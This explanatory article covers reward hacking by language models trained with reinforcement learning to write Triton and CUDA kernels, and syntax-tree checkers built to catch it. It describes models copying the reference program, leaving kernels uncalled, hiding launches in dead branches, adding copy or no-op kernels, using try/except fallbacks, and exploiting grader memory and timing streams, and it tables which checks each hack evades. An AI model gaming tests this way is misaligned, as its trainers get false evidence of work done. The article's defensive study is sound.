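# Checking by syntax tree that a model-written GPU kernel exists, is used and can run before it earns a reward

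## How can a model be rewarded for a GPU kernel it did not write?

A GPU (graphics processing unit) kernel is a function that runs in parallel on a GPU or similar accelerator and does one piece of numerical work, such as multiplying two matrices. Several research groups now train language models to write kernels through reinforcement learning, in which the model writes a program, an automatic grader tests and times it, and the resulting score is the reward that shapes what the model writes next. Models often earn that reward without writing a working kernel, by calling an existing library to do the computation. Training systems therefore parse the program into a syntax tree, a structured form of its source code, and withhold the reward if they find that the kernel is missing, is never called, or does no work.

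People want to automate kernel writing because doing it by hand is slow. Ouyang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *KernelBench*, note that FlashAttention, a kernel crucial for running Transformer models, came five years after the Transformer architecture, and that porting it to NVIDIA's Hopper GPUs took two years from their release. Training examples are also scarce. Tehrani, Emara and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation*, count 18,162 examples in KernelBook, a dataset of PyTorch and Triton code, against more than 96 million in the Python part of a general code dataset. Because models have so few examples to imitate, training them by rewarding their own attempts looks attractive.

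### PyTorch, Triton and the kernels underneath

PyTorch is a Python library for building neural networks. When a researcher writes `torch.relu(x)`, or `x @ W` for a matrix product, PyTorch calls a kernel that an expert has already written, so a plain PyTorch program runs kernels without adding new ones. The hardware vendor usually writes the kernels for matrix products. Triton's *Matrix Multiplication* tutorial gives NVIDIA's cuBLAS as a typical vendor library and describes such libraries as hard to adapt when a network needs an extra operation in the same step.

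To write a new kernel, a programmer can use CUDA, NVIDIA's platform for GPU code in the style of C++, or Triton, a language embedded in Python. A CUDA kernel describes the work of a single thread, whereas a Triton kernel describes what one program does with a whole block of numbers, a difference that Triton's documentation presents as the main premise of the project. The code can be short: OpenAI, in its post on Triton, reports peak performance for a matrix product with about 25 lines. As Triton's *Vector Addition* tutorial explains, the decorator `@triton.jit`, a line above an ordinary-looking Python function, defines that function as a kernel. Here is a very simple one, which copies an array:

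```python
@triton.jit
def copy_kernel(src, dst, n, BLOCK: tl.constexpr):
    i = tl.program_id(0) * BLOCK + tl.arange(0, BLOCK)
    v = tl.load(src + i, mask=i < n)
    tl.store(dst + i, v, mask=i < n)
```

Many instances of this function run at once. Each uses `program_id` to calculate its own block of positions, loads the numbers there and stores them at the destination. The mask keeps the last block from running past the end of the array. Starting a kernel on the device is called a launch, which in Triton is written `copy_kernel[grid](src, dst, ...)`, where `grid` sets the number of instances. This kernel compiles and runs on a GPU, but it only copies the numbers and computes nothing from them.

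### What a task looks like and how a grader scores it

KernelBench, a benchmark by Ouyang and colleagues, contains 250 PyTorch programs for which a model must write faster kernels. A hundred have a single operator, another hundred chain several operators, and fifty are whole networks. In each program, the `forward` method of a class named `Model` computes the output from the input, and a function named `get_inputs` generates random inputs of a fixed shape. The language model must answer with a class named `ModelNew` whose `forward` method returns the same output in less time.

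Take a layer that computes y = relu(xW + b), where x is the input matrix, W a matrix of weights, b a vector of biases, and relu replaces every negative number by zero. The reference program, whose output the generated code must match, could look like this:

```python
class Model(nn.Module):
    def __init__(self, n_in, n_out):
        super().__init__()
        self.W = nn.Parameter(torch.randn(n_in, n_out))
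        self.b = nn.Parameter(torch.randn(n_out))

    def forward(self, x):
        return torch.relu(x @ self.W + self.b)

def get_inputs():
    return [torch.randn(1024, 4096)]

def get_init_inputs():
    return [4096, 4096]
```

The grader gives `Model` and `ModelNew` the same W and b and runs both on five random inputs. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench* announcement sets an absolute and relative tolerance of 0.01 for comparing the outputs, to allow for lower precision and alternative algorithms. If the outputs match within that tolerance, the grader runs each class three times to warm up, then takes the mean time of 100 more runs. The speedup is the reference's time divided by the new program's time.

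In reinforcement learning, these measurements become the reward, and no person needs to read the answer. Tehrani and colleagues give zero reward if the code fails to compile or produces a wrong output. A correct kernel gets a reward between 0 and 1 that rises with its speed, and one that matches the speed of their baseline (PyTorch's own compiler) gets about half the maximum.

GRPO, a common training method for such rewards, samples several answers to the same task and scores each relative to the others. It then makes answers above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely. In *Kevin*, Baronio, Marsella and colleagues (2025) sampled 16 answers per task to train a kernel-writing model of the same name.

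### Why the reference program passes its own test

This procedure does not check who wrote the kernels that run. Suppose the model copies `Model`, renames the class `ModelNew` and submits it. The output matches the reference on every input, because it is the same program, and the speedup is 1.0. Baronio and colleagues found that their model was rewarded for such a copy.

Testing on more inputs would not catch a model that copies the reference, because the copy returns correct outputs. No procedure can decide in general whether two programs are equivalent, so Ouyang and colleagues tested whether five inputs were enough by running 100 generated kernels on five inputs and then on a hundred. The 50 kernels that passed all five also passed all hundred, and the 19 that returned wrong values failed every time. The sample is small, but it suggests that five random inputs catch ordinary mistakes quite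 well. An output test only checks whether two programs return the same outputs for the same inputs, and they can do so even if one contains a new kernel and the other only calls a library.

Speed measurements tend to favour a copy of the PyTorch code over a kernel the model wrote, because PyTorch's library kernels are so good. The model is supposed to beat PyTorch, and a copy can only match it, but the model's own kernel is often slower. The models that Ouyang and colleagues tested in early 2025 beat PyTorch on fewer than 20% of tasks on average. Models have since improved a great deal, but *KernelBench-Verified* (2026), which put seven frontier models through stricter correctness tests and compared them with a faster PyTorch setting, found none with an average speedup above 1 at any level of difficulty. GPT-5.5's average fell from 1.43 under the standard procedure to 0.88.

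A kernel that the model writes itself is often slower than the code it replaces, and it may not work at all. Before any extra training, GPT-5 produced a correct kernel at the first attempt on 43.7% of the problems that Tehrani and colleagues used, whereas a copy of the reference is always correct. GRPO strengthens the incentive to copy on the hardest tasks, where every real attempt to write a kernel may score zero. The copy is then the only answer that scores above the group's average, and Baronio and colleagues say this is why such answers were disproportionately reinforced in their early runs.

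Reward hacking is earning a high reward without doing the task that the reward should measure. Here it is mostly delegation, in which the submission leaves the computation to existing library operators.

### Six submissions for one task

Delegation can be obvious or well disguised. The six versions of `forward` below are for the layer y = relu(xW + b). `linear_relu` is a Triton kernel that computes the whole expression, `bias_relu` is a Triton kernel that adds b and applies relu, and `copy_kernel` is the kernel shown earlier. The dots stand for sizes and other launch details.

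```python
# A: one Triton kernel does everything
y = torch.empty(...)
linear_relu[grid](x, self.W, self.b, y, ...)
return y

# B: PyTorch only; the file contains no kernel
return torch.relu(x @ self.W + self.b)

# C: the file defines linear_relu, but nothing launches it
return torch.relu(x @ self.W + self.b)

# D: the launch sits in a branch that never runs
if x.dim() == 3:              # x always has 2 dimensions
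    y = torch.empty(...)
    linear_relu[grid](x, self.W, self.b, y, ...)
    return y
return torch.relu(x @ self.W + self.b)

# E: PyTorch does everything, a kernel copies the result
z = torch.relu(x @ self.W + self.b)
y = torch.empty_like(z)
copy_kernel[grid](z, y, ...)
return y

# F: PyTorch does the matrix product, a kernel does the rest
z = x @ self.W
y = torch.empty_like(z)
bias_relu[grid](z, self.b, y, ...)
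return y
```

All six submissions pass the output test, provided the kernels in A and F are correct. B and C execute exactly what the reference executes, so their speedup is 1.0. D adds one comparison, which takes almost no time. E is a little slower than the reference because it writes the output twice. Only A computes the whole layer in a new kernel, and it may well be the slowest of the six unless its matrix product is very well optimized.

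F is the awkward case because it is a legitimate answer under the rules that Ouyang and colleagues gave their models. Their prompt grants "complete freedom to choose the set of operators" to replace, and explicitly lets the models leave others unchanged. F may even be sensible engineering, because joining the bias and the relu in one kernel avoids writing an intermediate result to the GPU's slow memory and reading it back, and the vendor's matrix product is hard to improve on.

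With the sizes above, however, the matrix product takes about 34 billion operations, while the bias and relu together take about 8 million, a ratio of 4,096 to 1. (The split in running time is less uneven, because moving data also takes time.) Baronio and colleagues treated similar behavior as reward hacking. On tasks with several operators, their model fused the simple ones and left the convolution, the computationally heavy step, to PyTorch. Whether F is a hack therefore depends on the purpose of the training, and a checker can only enforce the rule its designers chose.

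### The hacks that Makora's team found

B to E are simplified, but real training runs produce all of them. Tehrani and colleagues at the company Makora fine-tuned GPT-5 to write Triton kernels and sorted the hacks they observed into six kinds.

| Kind of hack | What the code does in the team's example | Submission |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline kernel | `forward` simply calls PyTorch's LSTM, a standard recurrent layer | B |
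| Forgotten kernel | The file defines a kernel for positional embeddings and never calls it | C |
| Ghost optimization | A condition that is always true leads to PyTorch's attention operator; the kernel waits in the other branch | D |
| Identity kernel | PyTorch's GRU, another recurrent layer, does the work and a kernel copies its output | E |
| No-op kernel | One kernel adds zeros to a tensor, another multiplies a tensor by ones | close to E |
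| Unused output | A kernel multiplies matrices and adds a bias, but `forward` returns something else | none |

Like the identity kernel, the no-op kernel is a placeholder that the program launches although it contributes nothing. The identity kernel can be recognized from its body, which only loads and stores values. The body of the no-op kernel may be a perfectly good addition kernel, so reading it alone would not reveal that `forward` passes it zeros to add.

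In the unused-output case, the kernel does real arithmetic on real data, but the program throws the result away and `forward` returns a value that comes from PyTorch. F has no counterpart among the six kinds.

These patterns also occur beyond GPT-5 and Triton. The Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab's *KernelBench v0.1* release notes list common hacks in CUDA submissions. Two of them match B and C, in which the model calls high-level operators in place of a kernel, or writes a kernel and never calls it. The other two exploit the way the grader works. In one, the submission does nothing, and the grader reads the correct answer from memory that the reference program has just used. In the other, the grader doesn't time the computation because the submission runs it on a different GPU stream (a separate queue of work) from the one being timed.

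### What a syntax tree shows

An abstract syntax tree (AST) is the tree of definitions, calls and expressions that a parser builds from source code without running it. For submission E, the tree contains a node for the function `copy_kernel`, with the decorator `triton.jit` attached, and a node for the class `ModelNew`. The `ModelNew` node contains `forward`, which contains the kernel launch, a call node whose inner part is the name `copy_kernel` with `grid` in square brackets. The tree omits comments and spacing, so if a file mentions `@triton.jit` only in a comment, a text search finds a match but the tree contains no kernel. Tehrani and colleagues also use the tree to recognize answers they have graded before. They parse each program, strip the docstrings and print it back from the tree, so that answers that differ only in comments or formatting become identical. Over three weeks, this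 raised the share of answers with a stored grade to about 16% and saved 227.6 hours of repeated evaluation.

A checker has to answer three questions about a submission: does the kernel exist, does the program use it, and does it run? B fails at once because its tree contains no kernel. C contains a kernel, but no chain of references leads to it from `forward`. The source code alone is enough to reject both. D is harder to reject because its tree contains both a kernel and a launch inside `forward`. The launch never runs because x never has three dimensions, but the tree doesn't show what shape the inputs have. E passes all three checks if "use" only means that the program launches the kernel, because its kernel runs on every input and `forward` returns the kernel's output. To reject E, a checker must require the kernel to do some of the computation, but F meets that requirement with a kernel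 that does only one four-thousandth of the arithmetic.

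## How does a syntax tree show that a kernel exists?

A checker must establish that a submission contains a kernel before it examines what the kernel does. Early checkers searched the submitted text for required or forbidden words. This led to mistakes, so later systems parse the program into a syntax tree first.

### Banned words

Baronio and colleagues gave zero reward to any answer that contained one of a few strings, and they banned each string in response to a hack they had seen in training. They banned `torch.nn` and `torch.nn.functional`, the parts of PyTorch that hold its ready-made layers and functions, after the model answered a relu task by applying PyTorch's own `torch.nn.ReLU()` to the input.

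The bans on `try` and `except`, Python's keywords for catching errors, addressed a fallback in which the model put a faulty CUDA kernel in the `try` block and PyTorch's relu in the `except` block. When the kernel failed, the program caught the error and PyTorch returned the correct output.

They also banned `pass`, a statement that does nothing. It appeared in submissions of this form:

```python
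class ModelNew(nn.Module):
    def forward(self, x):
        ...                  # launches a CUDA kernel

class ModelNew(Model):       # replaces the class above
    pass
```

When a file defines the same name twice, Python keeps the later definition. The second `ModelNew` inherits `forward` unchanged from the reference program, so the grader compares the reference with itself. Python doesn't allow an empty class body, and `pass` is the usual filler. A docstring or `...` also works, so a ban on `pass` would miss both.

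KernelBench acquired a similar filter later. In its notes on v0.1, the Stanford Scaling Intelligence Lab still advised users to inspect high-scoring outputs by hand, whatever automated checks they had. In December 2025 the GitHub user simonguozirui (2025), in *Kernel Static Checker*, proposed a function that takes a submission and the name of the language its kernel should use, and returns a verdict with a list of errors and a list of warnings. It looks for three groups of patterns:

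- ways around the task, namely wrapped PyTorch calls, `try`/`except` fallbacks and inheritance from the reference
- high-level PyTorch operations, some of which the user can choose to forbid
- features of the chosen kernel language, which must be present

All of these checks used regular expressions, which are patterns for matching text. The proposal left syntax trees for future work, and it states that the list of checks was incomplete and did not replace run-time checks. Separating errors from warnings makes sense for this kind of tool, because legitimate code can contain a suspicious word.

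### Where text matching goes wrong

A text search matches a word wherever it appears, whether in code or in a docstring. One of the tasks that Baronio and colleagues print has a docstring describing the "forward pass of the model". A literal search for `pass` would give zero reward to any submission that keeps this docstring, even if its kernel is excellent.

The ban on `torch.nn` has the same problem on a larger scale. Baronio and colleagues' prompt allows the model to take parameters and containers from `torch.nn`, and its sample answer imports the module. The kernel they highlight from the trained model uses `torch.nn.Module` and `torch.nn.Parameter`. A literal ban would reject both the sample answer and this kernel, so their actual check must have made exceptions, which the paper does not list.

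Text matching also misses things it should catch. This fragment does the whole layer in PyTorch:

```python
from torch import nn
y = nn.ReLU()(x @ self.W + self.b)
```

The string `torch.nn` doesn't occur in it, because the import puts other words between `torch` and `nn`. Submission B also gets past the ban, because it uses `torch.relu` and the matrix product `@`, which are not in `torch.nn`.

A text search for a required string such as `@triton.jit` accepts a program that mentions it only in a comment, and it misses a real kernel if the program imports the decorator with `from triton import jit` and marks the kernel with `@jit`.

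A better pattern can fix any one of these cases, but each new spelling may need another pattern. PyTorch's developers ran into this limit with *check_kernel_launches.py*, a script that uses regular expressions to look for CUDA launches in their own code. In a comment in Debian's copy of the script, they acknowledge that complete detection would need a syntax tree for C++.

### The tree of a small program

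Python's standard library can build a syntax tree with `ast.parse`, a function in its `ast` module. Here is the copying kernel from the first section again, with its body left out and a few things added:

```python
import triton
import triton.language as tl

# TODO: write relu_kernel with @triton.jit
@triton.autotune(configs=CONFIGS, key=["n"])
@triton.jit
def copy_kernel(src, dst, n, BLOCK: tl.constexpr):
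    """Copy n numbers from src to dst."""
    ...
```

The extra decorator, `triton.autotune`, makes Triton try several settings for the kernel and keep the fastest. `CONFIGS` stands for the list of settings. The file never defines it, which would stop the program from running but makes no difference to the parser. `ast.dump` prints the tree, and the part that matters looks like this:

```
Module(body=[
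  Import(names=[alias(name='triton')]),
  Import(names=[alias(name='triton.language', asname='tl')]),
  FunctionDef(
    name='copy_kernel',
    args=...,
    body=[Expr(value=Constant(value='Copy n numbers from src to dst.')), ...],
    decorator_list=[
      Call(func=Attribute(value=Name(id='triton'), attr='autotune'), ...),
      Attribute(value=Name(id='triton'), attr='jit')])])
```

Each `Import` node records a module and, under `asname`, the local name that the program gives it. The `FunctionDef` node represents the function, and its `decorator_list` holds the decorators from top to bottom. `triton.jit` appears as the attribute `jit` of the name `triton`. The tree omits the comment, which falsely mentions a second kernel. The docstring remains as a string constant, so a checker won't mistake it for a decorator.

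The `@triton.jit` decorator is a good thing to look for because it turns a Python function into a GPU kernel. As OpenAI explains in its post on Triton, the decorator walks the function's syntax tree and generates GPU code from it. Without the decorator or an equivalent call to `triton.jit`, the function remains ordinary Python.

### What the tree leaves out

Tehrani and colleagues rely on the missing comments when they look up answers that they have already graded. They print each program back from its tree with `ast.unparse`, which always uses the same layout. Take these two versions of a line:

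```python
v = tl.load(src+i, mask=(i<n))      # read one block

v = tl.load(src + i,
            mask=i < n)
```

Both come back as `v = tl.load(src + i, mask=i < n)`. Python compiles a program from its tree, so two programs with the same tree do the same thing and can share a grade.

The method doesn't recognize all equivalent code, though. If the model renames `v` to `value`, or writes `n > i` for `i < n`, the tree changes and the system grades the answer again, although the computation is the same. Tehrani and colleagues don't report how often comparing the raw text would have found a stored grade, so it is unclear how much of the saved evaluation time was due to the tree.

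### The existence test

A checker that wants to know whether a kernel exists has to go through the functions in the tree and look for `triton.jit` among their decorators. The only complication is that a program can import Triton under another name. This function handles the common cases:

```python
import ast

def find_kernels(source):
    tree, origin = ast.parse(source), {}
    for node in ast.walk(tree):
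        if isinstance(node, (ast.Import, ast.ImportFrom)):
            module = getattr(node, "module", None)
            for a in node.names:
                full = f"{module}.{a.name}" if module else a.name
                origin[a.asname or a.name] = full

    def full_name(d):
        head, dot, rest = ast.unparse(getattr(d, "func", d)).partition(".")
        return origin.get(head, head) + dot + rest

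    return [f.name for f in ast.walk(tree) if isinstance(f, ast.FunctionDef)
            and "triton.jit" in map(full_name, f.decorator_list)]
```

The loop builds a dictionary from local names to full ones. `import triton as tr` maps `tr` to `triton`, and `from triton import jit` maps `jit` to `triton.jit`. The inner function takes one decorator, drops its arguments if it has any, and replaces the first part of the name with the full one, so that `tr.jit` becomes `triton.jit`. The last two lines return the name of every function that has `triton.jit` anywhere in its list of decorators, so a function with `autotune` above `jit` is still included. An empty result means the file contains no kernel. If the file isn't valid Python, `ast.parse` raises an error, and the checker can reject the submission immediately.

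The table compares this function with a plain search for the string `@triton.jit`.

| What the file contains | Text search | `find_kernels` |
|---|---|---|
| `@triton.jit` above a function, with or without `autotune` | kernel | kernel |
| `@tr.jit`, after `import triton as tr` | none (wrong) | kernel |
| `@jit`, after `from triton import jit` | none (wrong) | kernel |
| `@triton.jit` only in a comment or a string | kernel (wrong) | none |
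| `@k`, after the assignment `k = triton.jit` | none (wrong) | none (wrong) |
| `@triton.jit`, where `triton` is a dummy class defined in the file | kernel (wrong) | kernel (wrong) |

The function gets the last two rows wrong because it follows imports but ignores assignments and class definitions. A longer version could follow those too, but Python has so many ways to give an object a new name that the function would always miss some.

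In training, I expect accepting a dummy class to do more harm than rejecting a real kernel for an odd spelling, because a model rewarded for dummy classes will produce more of them, while a model that loses its reward over spelling can learn the usual one. In a benchmark, the model doesn't learn from the result, so a wrongly rejected kernel makes the score wrong.

Tehrani and colleagues start their static analysis by parsing the submission and collecting the functions decorated with `@triton.jit`. A CUDA kernel is usually C++ source inside a Python string, which the tree shows only as a constant, so they look for a call that registers the string as a kernel. *Demystifying the Autoresearch Harness* (2026) instead requires the CUDA source to contain a function marked as a kernel.

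Checkers in practical use often combine the syntax tree with other tools. *CodeChecker*, a static checker on the code platform GitCode, uses `ast.parse`, regular expressions and a test that imports resolve. Besides looking for a kernel, it catches syntax errors and stray text that isn't code, which avoids a wasted run on the device. It also requires every `@triton.autotune` to declare `restore_value`, an argument that resets chosen arrays between trial runs, so that a kernel that overwrites its input starts each trial with the same values.

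### One rejection out of six

`find_kernels` returns `linear_relu` for submissions A, C and D, `copy_kernel` for E and `bias_relu` for F. It returns an empty list only for B, so the existence test rejects only B. C does exactly the same computation as B but passes because its file has an extra function, `linear_relu`.

Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *AutoTriton*, trained a model under a rule of roughly this strength. AutoTriton is a model with 8 billion parameters that first learned from examples of Triton code (supervised fine-tuning) and then went through reinforcement learning with GRPO. Its reward for an answer *a* has only two values:

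R(*a*) = 1 if is_Triton(*a*) and test_passed(*a*), and 0 otherwise.

The first condition is a "rule-based linter", a program that checks source code against a set of rules without running it, and the second is the usual test of outputs against the PyTorch reference. Li and colleagues say the linter tests whether the code conforms to the Triton language and should stop the model from passing the tests with plain PyTorch. They don't list the rules or say whether the linter parses the code or matches text. The one rule they name is the presence of `@triton.jit`, which they use to count outputs without a kernel.

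They made that count on two benchmarks, the first level of KernelBench and TritonBench-T, a set of tasks modelled on PyTorch's own functions.

| Outputs without `@triton.jit` | TritonBench-T (166 tasks) | KernelBench level 1 (100 tasks) |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 66 | 10 |
| After supervised fine-tuning | 4 | 4 |
| After reinforcement learning without is_Triton | 18 | 25 |
| After reinforcement learning with is_Triton | 5 | 6 |

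Supervised fine-tuning had already taught the model to write the decorator almost every time. When reinforcement learning then rewarded only passing the output test, the number of KernelBench outputs without a kernel rose from 4 to 25. With is_Triton also in the reward, the number stayed close to 4. The check therefore seems to have prevented the increase, though the counts are small and come from a single comparison.

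The count also uses the same kind of rule as the reward, and a model can satisfy such a rule without doing the task. Li and colleagues found outputs that matched F, with a Triton kernel for the relu and PyTorch for the convolution before it, and outputs that matched C, with a kernel that nothing calls. They describe such low-quality implementations as highly prevalent in all the models they evaluated. When they skipped the supervised stage and went straight to reinforcement learning, the reward still rose, but most of the outputs matched C.

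## How does a checker establish that the kernel is called?

Submission C passes the existence test, although its `forward` never uses the kernel. AutoTriton still produced answers like this after training. *Dr. Kernel* (2026) tested the released model and found hacks in about 10% of its answers on the first level of KernelBench, including kernels that the program never calls. To reject C, a checker has to start at the program's entry point, the class `ModelNew`, and check whether it calls a kernel, either directly or through other code.

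### Makora's reachability analysis

Tehrani and colleagues do this in three steps:

1. List the file's kernels, by their `@triton.jit` decorator or, for CUDA, by their registration through `load_inline`, which compiles C++ source from a string.
2. Start at the entry class and collect every name that occurs in it. If a name belongs to a function or class defined at the top level of the file, collect the names in its body as well, and continue until nothing new turns up.
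3. Check whether the collected names include at least one kernel. If they don't, the reward is zero.

For Triton kernels, these steps fit in a short function that reuses `find_kernels`:

```python
def reachable_kernels(source, entry="ModelNew"):
    defs = {n.name: n for n in ast.parse(source).body
            if isinstance(n, (ast.FunctionDef, ast.ClassDef))}
    seen, todo = {entry}, [entry]
    while todo:
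        name = todo.pop()
        if name not in defs:
            continue
        for node in ast.walk(defs[name]):
            if isinstance(node, ast.Name) and node.id not in seen:
                seen.add(node.id)
                todo.append(node.id)
    return [k for k in find_kernels(source) if k in seen]
```

`defs` maps the name of each top-level function or class to its node in the tree. `todo` is the worklist, which holds the names still to be looked up. `seen` holds every name found so far, so no name enters the worklist twice and the loop ends even if two functions call each other. Here is what happens with A and C, leaving aside any names in the omitted launch details:

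| Step | Submission A | Submission C |
|---|---|---|
| Start | `ModelNew` | `ModelNew` |
| Names in `ModelNew` | `nn`, `super`, `self`, `torch`, `n_in`, `n_out`, `x`, `y`, `grid`, `linear_relu` | `nn`, `super`, `self`, `torch`, `n_in`, `n_out`, `x` |
| Top-level definitions among them | `linear_relu` | none |
| Names in `linear_relu` | `triton`, `tl` and the kernel's own variables | not examined |
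| Result | one kernel reached | no kernel reached, zero reward |

The function also rejects the double definition of `ModelNew` that Baronio and colleagues saw in training. `defs` keeps the last definition of a name, as Python does. The second `ModelNew` contains only the name `Model`, so the function follows that name to the reference program and finds no kernel.

### What a launch looks like in the tree

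The launch in A, `linear_relu[grid](x, self.W, self.b, y, ...)`, has this tree:

```
Call(
  func=Subscript(
    value=Name(id='linear_relu'),
    slice=Name(id='grid')),
  args=[Name(id='x'),
        Attribute(value=Name(id='self'), attr='W'), ...])
```

According to Python's *ast* documentation, a `Call` node stores whatever is being called in its `func` field. In an ordinary call such as `f(x)`, that field holds the name `f`. In a kernel launch such as `kernel[grid](x)`, it holds a `Subscript`, the node for square brackets, and the kernel's name is one level further down. This matches what happens when the program runs. According to Triton's tutorial, indexing a decorated function with a grid returns a callable kernel, which the program then calls with its arguments.

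A tool that looks only for calls to plain names will therefore find no launch in A or any other program that launches kernels this way. General tools for analyzing Python have trouble with this form too, because it usually means something else. In `table['h']()`, for example, the program takes a function out of a dictionary and calls it. Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski (2026), in *When Static Reachability Says No*, tried that line on two releases of Joern, an open-source code analysis tool, and neither release linked the call to the function in the dictionary. Another tool, PyCG, treats a lookup `x["key"]` like the attribute `x.key`. Given a launch, PyCG would look for a function stored inside `linear_relu` and find none, so it would probably need a special rule for Triton.

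Makora's analysis avoids the problem because it collects names from every kind of node, so it finds `linear_relu` in the launch without recognizing the line as a launch.

### A mention is not a launch

Tehrani and colleagues say the analysis enforces that the code contains a kernel that is "actually launched during evaluation". The three steps only establish that the kernel's name occurs somewhere in code that the entry class refers to. Both of these versions of `forward` would pass, if the file also defines `linear_relu`:

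```python
# mentions the kernel without launching it
_ = linear_relu
return torch.relu(x @ self.W + self.b)

# gives a local variable the kernel's name
linear_relu = torch.relu(x @ self.W + self.b)
return linear_relu
```

The second could happen by accident, since a model may well give the kernel and its result the same name. An uncalled method of `ModelNew` that launches the kernel would also pass the check, because the search covers the whole class.

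D also passes, because the traversal collects names from both branches of an `if` statement without evaluating the condition, and so finds `linear_relu` in the branch that never runs. Makora's example of ghost optimization passes for the same reason. The analysis can reject two of the six kinds of hack that Tehrani and colleagues list: the baseline kernel and the forgotten kernel. In the other four, the program refers to its kernel, so the team relies on an LLM judge, a second language model that looks for hacks, to catch them. The team doesn't report how many submissions the reachability analysis rejected.

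Requiring only one kernel to be called can also lead GRPO to reinforce untested code. Suppose E's file included an unused matrix kernel, `linear_relu`, alongside `copy_kernel`. `copy_kernel` would satisfy the check, and if the answer scored above its group's average, GRPO would reinforce all of it, including `linear_relu`, which no test has run.

The analysis can also reject genuine work. PyTorch programmers often wrap a kernel in a class that defines its gradient, and then give the wrapper a short name:

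```python
class LinearRelu(torch.autograd.Function):
    ...                        # launches linear_relu

fused = LinearRelu.apply       # forward calls fused(x, ...)
```

`fused` is a variable, not a function or class definition, so the search as Tehrani and colleagues describe it stops there, before reaching the kernel. A checker can fix this by also following top-level assignments. The call `globals()["linear_" + self.act][grid](...)` is much harder to handle because it builds the kernel's name while the program runs, so the syntax tree contains only the pieces of the name.

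### Two kinds of error in a call graph

The usual tool for checking reachability in program analysis is a call graph, in which each node is a function and an edge from one function to another means that the first may call the second. A graph built from source code can contain edges for calls that never happen, which is called over-approximation, or lack edges for calls that do happen. If a checker rejects every program with no path to a kernel, a false edge can lead it to accept a hack, and a missing edge can lead it to deny a genuine program its reward.

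*PyCG* (Salis, Sotiropoulos and colleagues, 2021) presents one of the standard tools for building call graphs in Python. The tool first works out which functions each name could refer to, by following assignments, arguments and return values until the result stops changing. It then goes through the calls and draws an edge to every function that the called name could refer to. This handles programs that pass a function around before calling it, which is common in Python.

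By design, PyCG follows both branches of an `if` statement without evaluating the condition, which keeps the analysis fast but adds edges to the call graph for code that may never run. It also ignores `eval`, which runs a string as code, and the effects of `getattr`, which looks up an attribute by a name held in a string, so calls made through either can be missing from the graph.

On average, about 99.2% of the edges that PyCG drew were correct (its precision), and it found about 69.9% of the edges it should have found (its recall). The precision figure is less reassuring for a reward checker, because neither of the benchmarks used to test PyCG includes anything like D. One consists of 112 small programs without conditionals. The other has five real packages whose call graphs the first author drew up by reading the code, which doesn't show which branches run. Nobody wrote the programs in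 either benchmark to fool the tool. *CPyGraph* (2026), a newer analyzer, does no better than PyCG on the small programs. Both produce a graph without false edges for 111 of them and without missing edges for 103.

Recall looks worse when researchers compare the graphs with the calls programs make when they run. *DyPyBench* (Bouzenia, Krishan and Pradel, 2024) recorded these calls for Python projects. According to Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski, PyCG's graphs contained only 49% of them across 39 projects, mostly because PyCG doesn't model calls on built-in types such as lists. Those calls rarely matter for finding a kernel, so the figure probably overstates the problem here.

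To test verdicts of "unreachable", Zięba-Kozarzewski and Grzegorzewski used Joern's call graph to list the functions that no path led to in two command-line programs, and then ran the programs.

| Program | Functions judged unreachable | Of these, functions that ran |
|---|---|---|
| asciinema | 123 | 113 |
| Sublist3r | 24 | 19 |

These error rates are not typical, because the authors chose programs on which Joern and a hand-drawn call graph disagreed. For a kernel checker, the causes of the errors matter more than the rates. Most of the missing edges were calls to functions or classes passed around as values, or calls with no call expression in the source, such as those that a `with` block triggers. A few missing edges accounted for a large share of the unreachable functions, since everything below a missing edge becomes unreachable. In asciinema, adding four edges made 50 of the 113 functions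 reachable, but reaching all 113 took 50 edges.

A KernelBench submission is much smaller than asciinema, but it may have only one chain from `ModelNew` to the kernel, and if the checker misses a single link in that chain, the submission earns zero reward. This is a good argument for Makora's crude method of collecting names, which misses fewer links than resolving calls does but lets more hacks through. In asciinema, Joern failed to connect the line that registers a class with `set_defaults(cmd=RecordCommand)` to the line that later creates it with `args.cmd(...)`. A search that collects names would find `RecordCommand` in the first line without having to resolve the second.

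More precise analysis can remove some false edges. *Scalable and Precise Application-Centered Call Graph Construction for Python* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2023) presents a tool that starts from a chosen entry function and tracks the order of statements. If a program sets `k = copy_kernel`, then `k = linear_relu`, and then calls `k`, the tool links the call only to `linear_relu`, whereas PyCG links it to both functions. But the tool analyzes both branches of an `if` statement and merges the results, so it would still find a route to the kernel in D.

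### Stricter rules and what they cost

A checker can tighten Makora's rule in at least three ways. The first is to start the search from `forward` instead of the whole class, which excludes methods that nothing calls. *Compaction-Aware Reinforcement Learning For Ascend Triton Kernel Generation* (2026) starts there and follows helper functions in the same file. This is harder because PyTorch programs usually create their layers in `__init__` and use them in `forward`. If `__init__` contains `self.act = TritonLinearRelu()`, `forward` may contain only `self.act(x)`, and the checker has to work out what `self.act` is before it can continue.

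The checker can also require a launch instead of a mention, by looking for a `Call` on a `Subscript` whose value is the name of a kernel. This rejects both versions of `forward` shown above. It also rejects a program that passes the kernel to a function that launches it, because the name before the square brackets is then the function's parameter, not the kernel. Some libraries require programs to pass the kernel this way. In JAX, another Python library for numerical computing, a program passes the kernel to `triton_call` as the argument `kernel=add_kernel` and never writes the brackets.

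Finally, the checker can require the program to launch every kernel in the file, so that none goes unused. But not every function marked `@triton.jit` is meant to be launched. lweitkamp notes in a tutorial that a decorated function can use other decorated functions, so a kernel may call a helper that carries the same decorator. A better rule would also accept functions that a launched kernel calls. *DRTriton* (2026) avoids this problem by prompting the model to write exactly one decorated function and an entry point that launches it, which rules out helpers and any solution that needs two kernels in sequence.

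The table shows how these rules would treat eight programs. The rule in the second column starts from `forward` and follows the class's own methods. The rules in the third and fourth columns start from the whole class, as Makora's rule does.

| Program | Makora's rule | Start from `forward` | Require a launch | Launch every kernel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C, with `_ = linear_relu` added to `forward` | pass (wrong) | pass (wrong) | reject | reject |
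| C, with an uncalled method that launches `linear_relu` | pass (wrong) | reject | pass (wrong) | pass (wrong) |
| E, with an unused `linear_relu` in the file | pass (wrong) | pass (wrong) | pass (wrong) | reject |
| D | pass (wrong) | pass (wrong) | pass (wrong) | pass (wrong) |
| Genuine, kernel in a layer created in `__init__` | pass | reject (wrong) | pass | pass |
| Genuine, kernel passed to a function that launches it | pass | pass | reject (wrong) | reject (wrong) |
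| Genuine, kernel with a decorated helper | pass | pass | pass | reject (wrong) |
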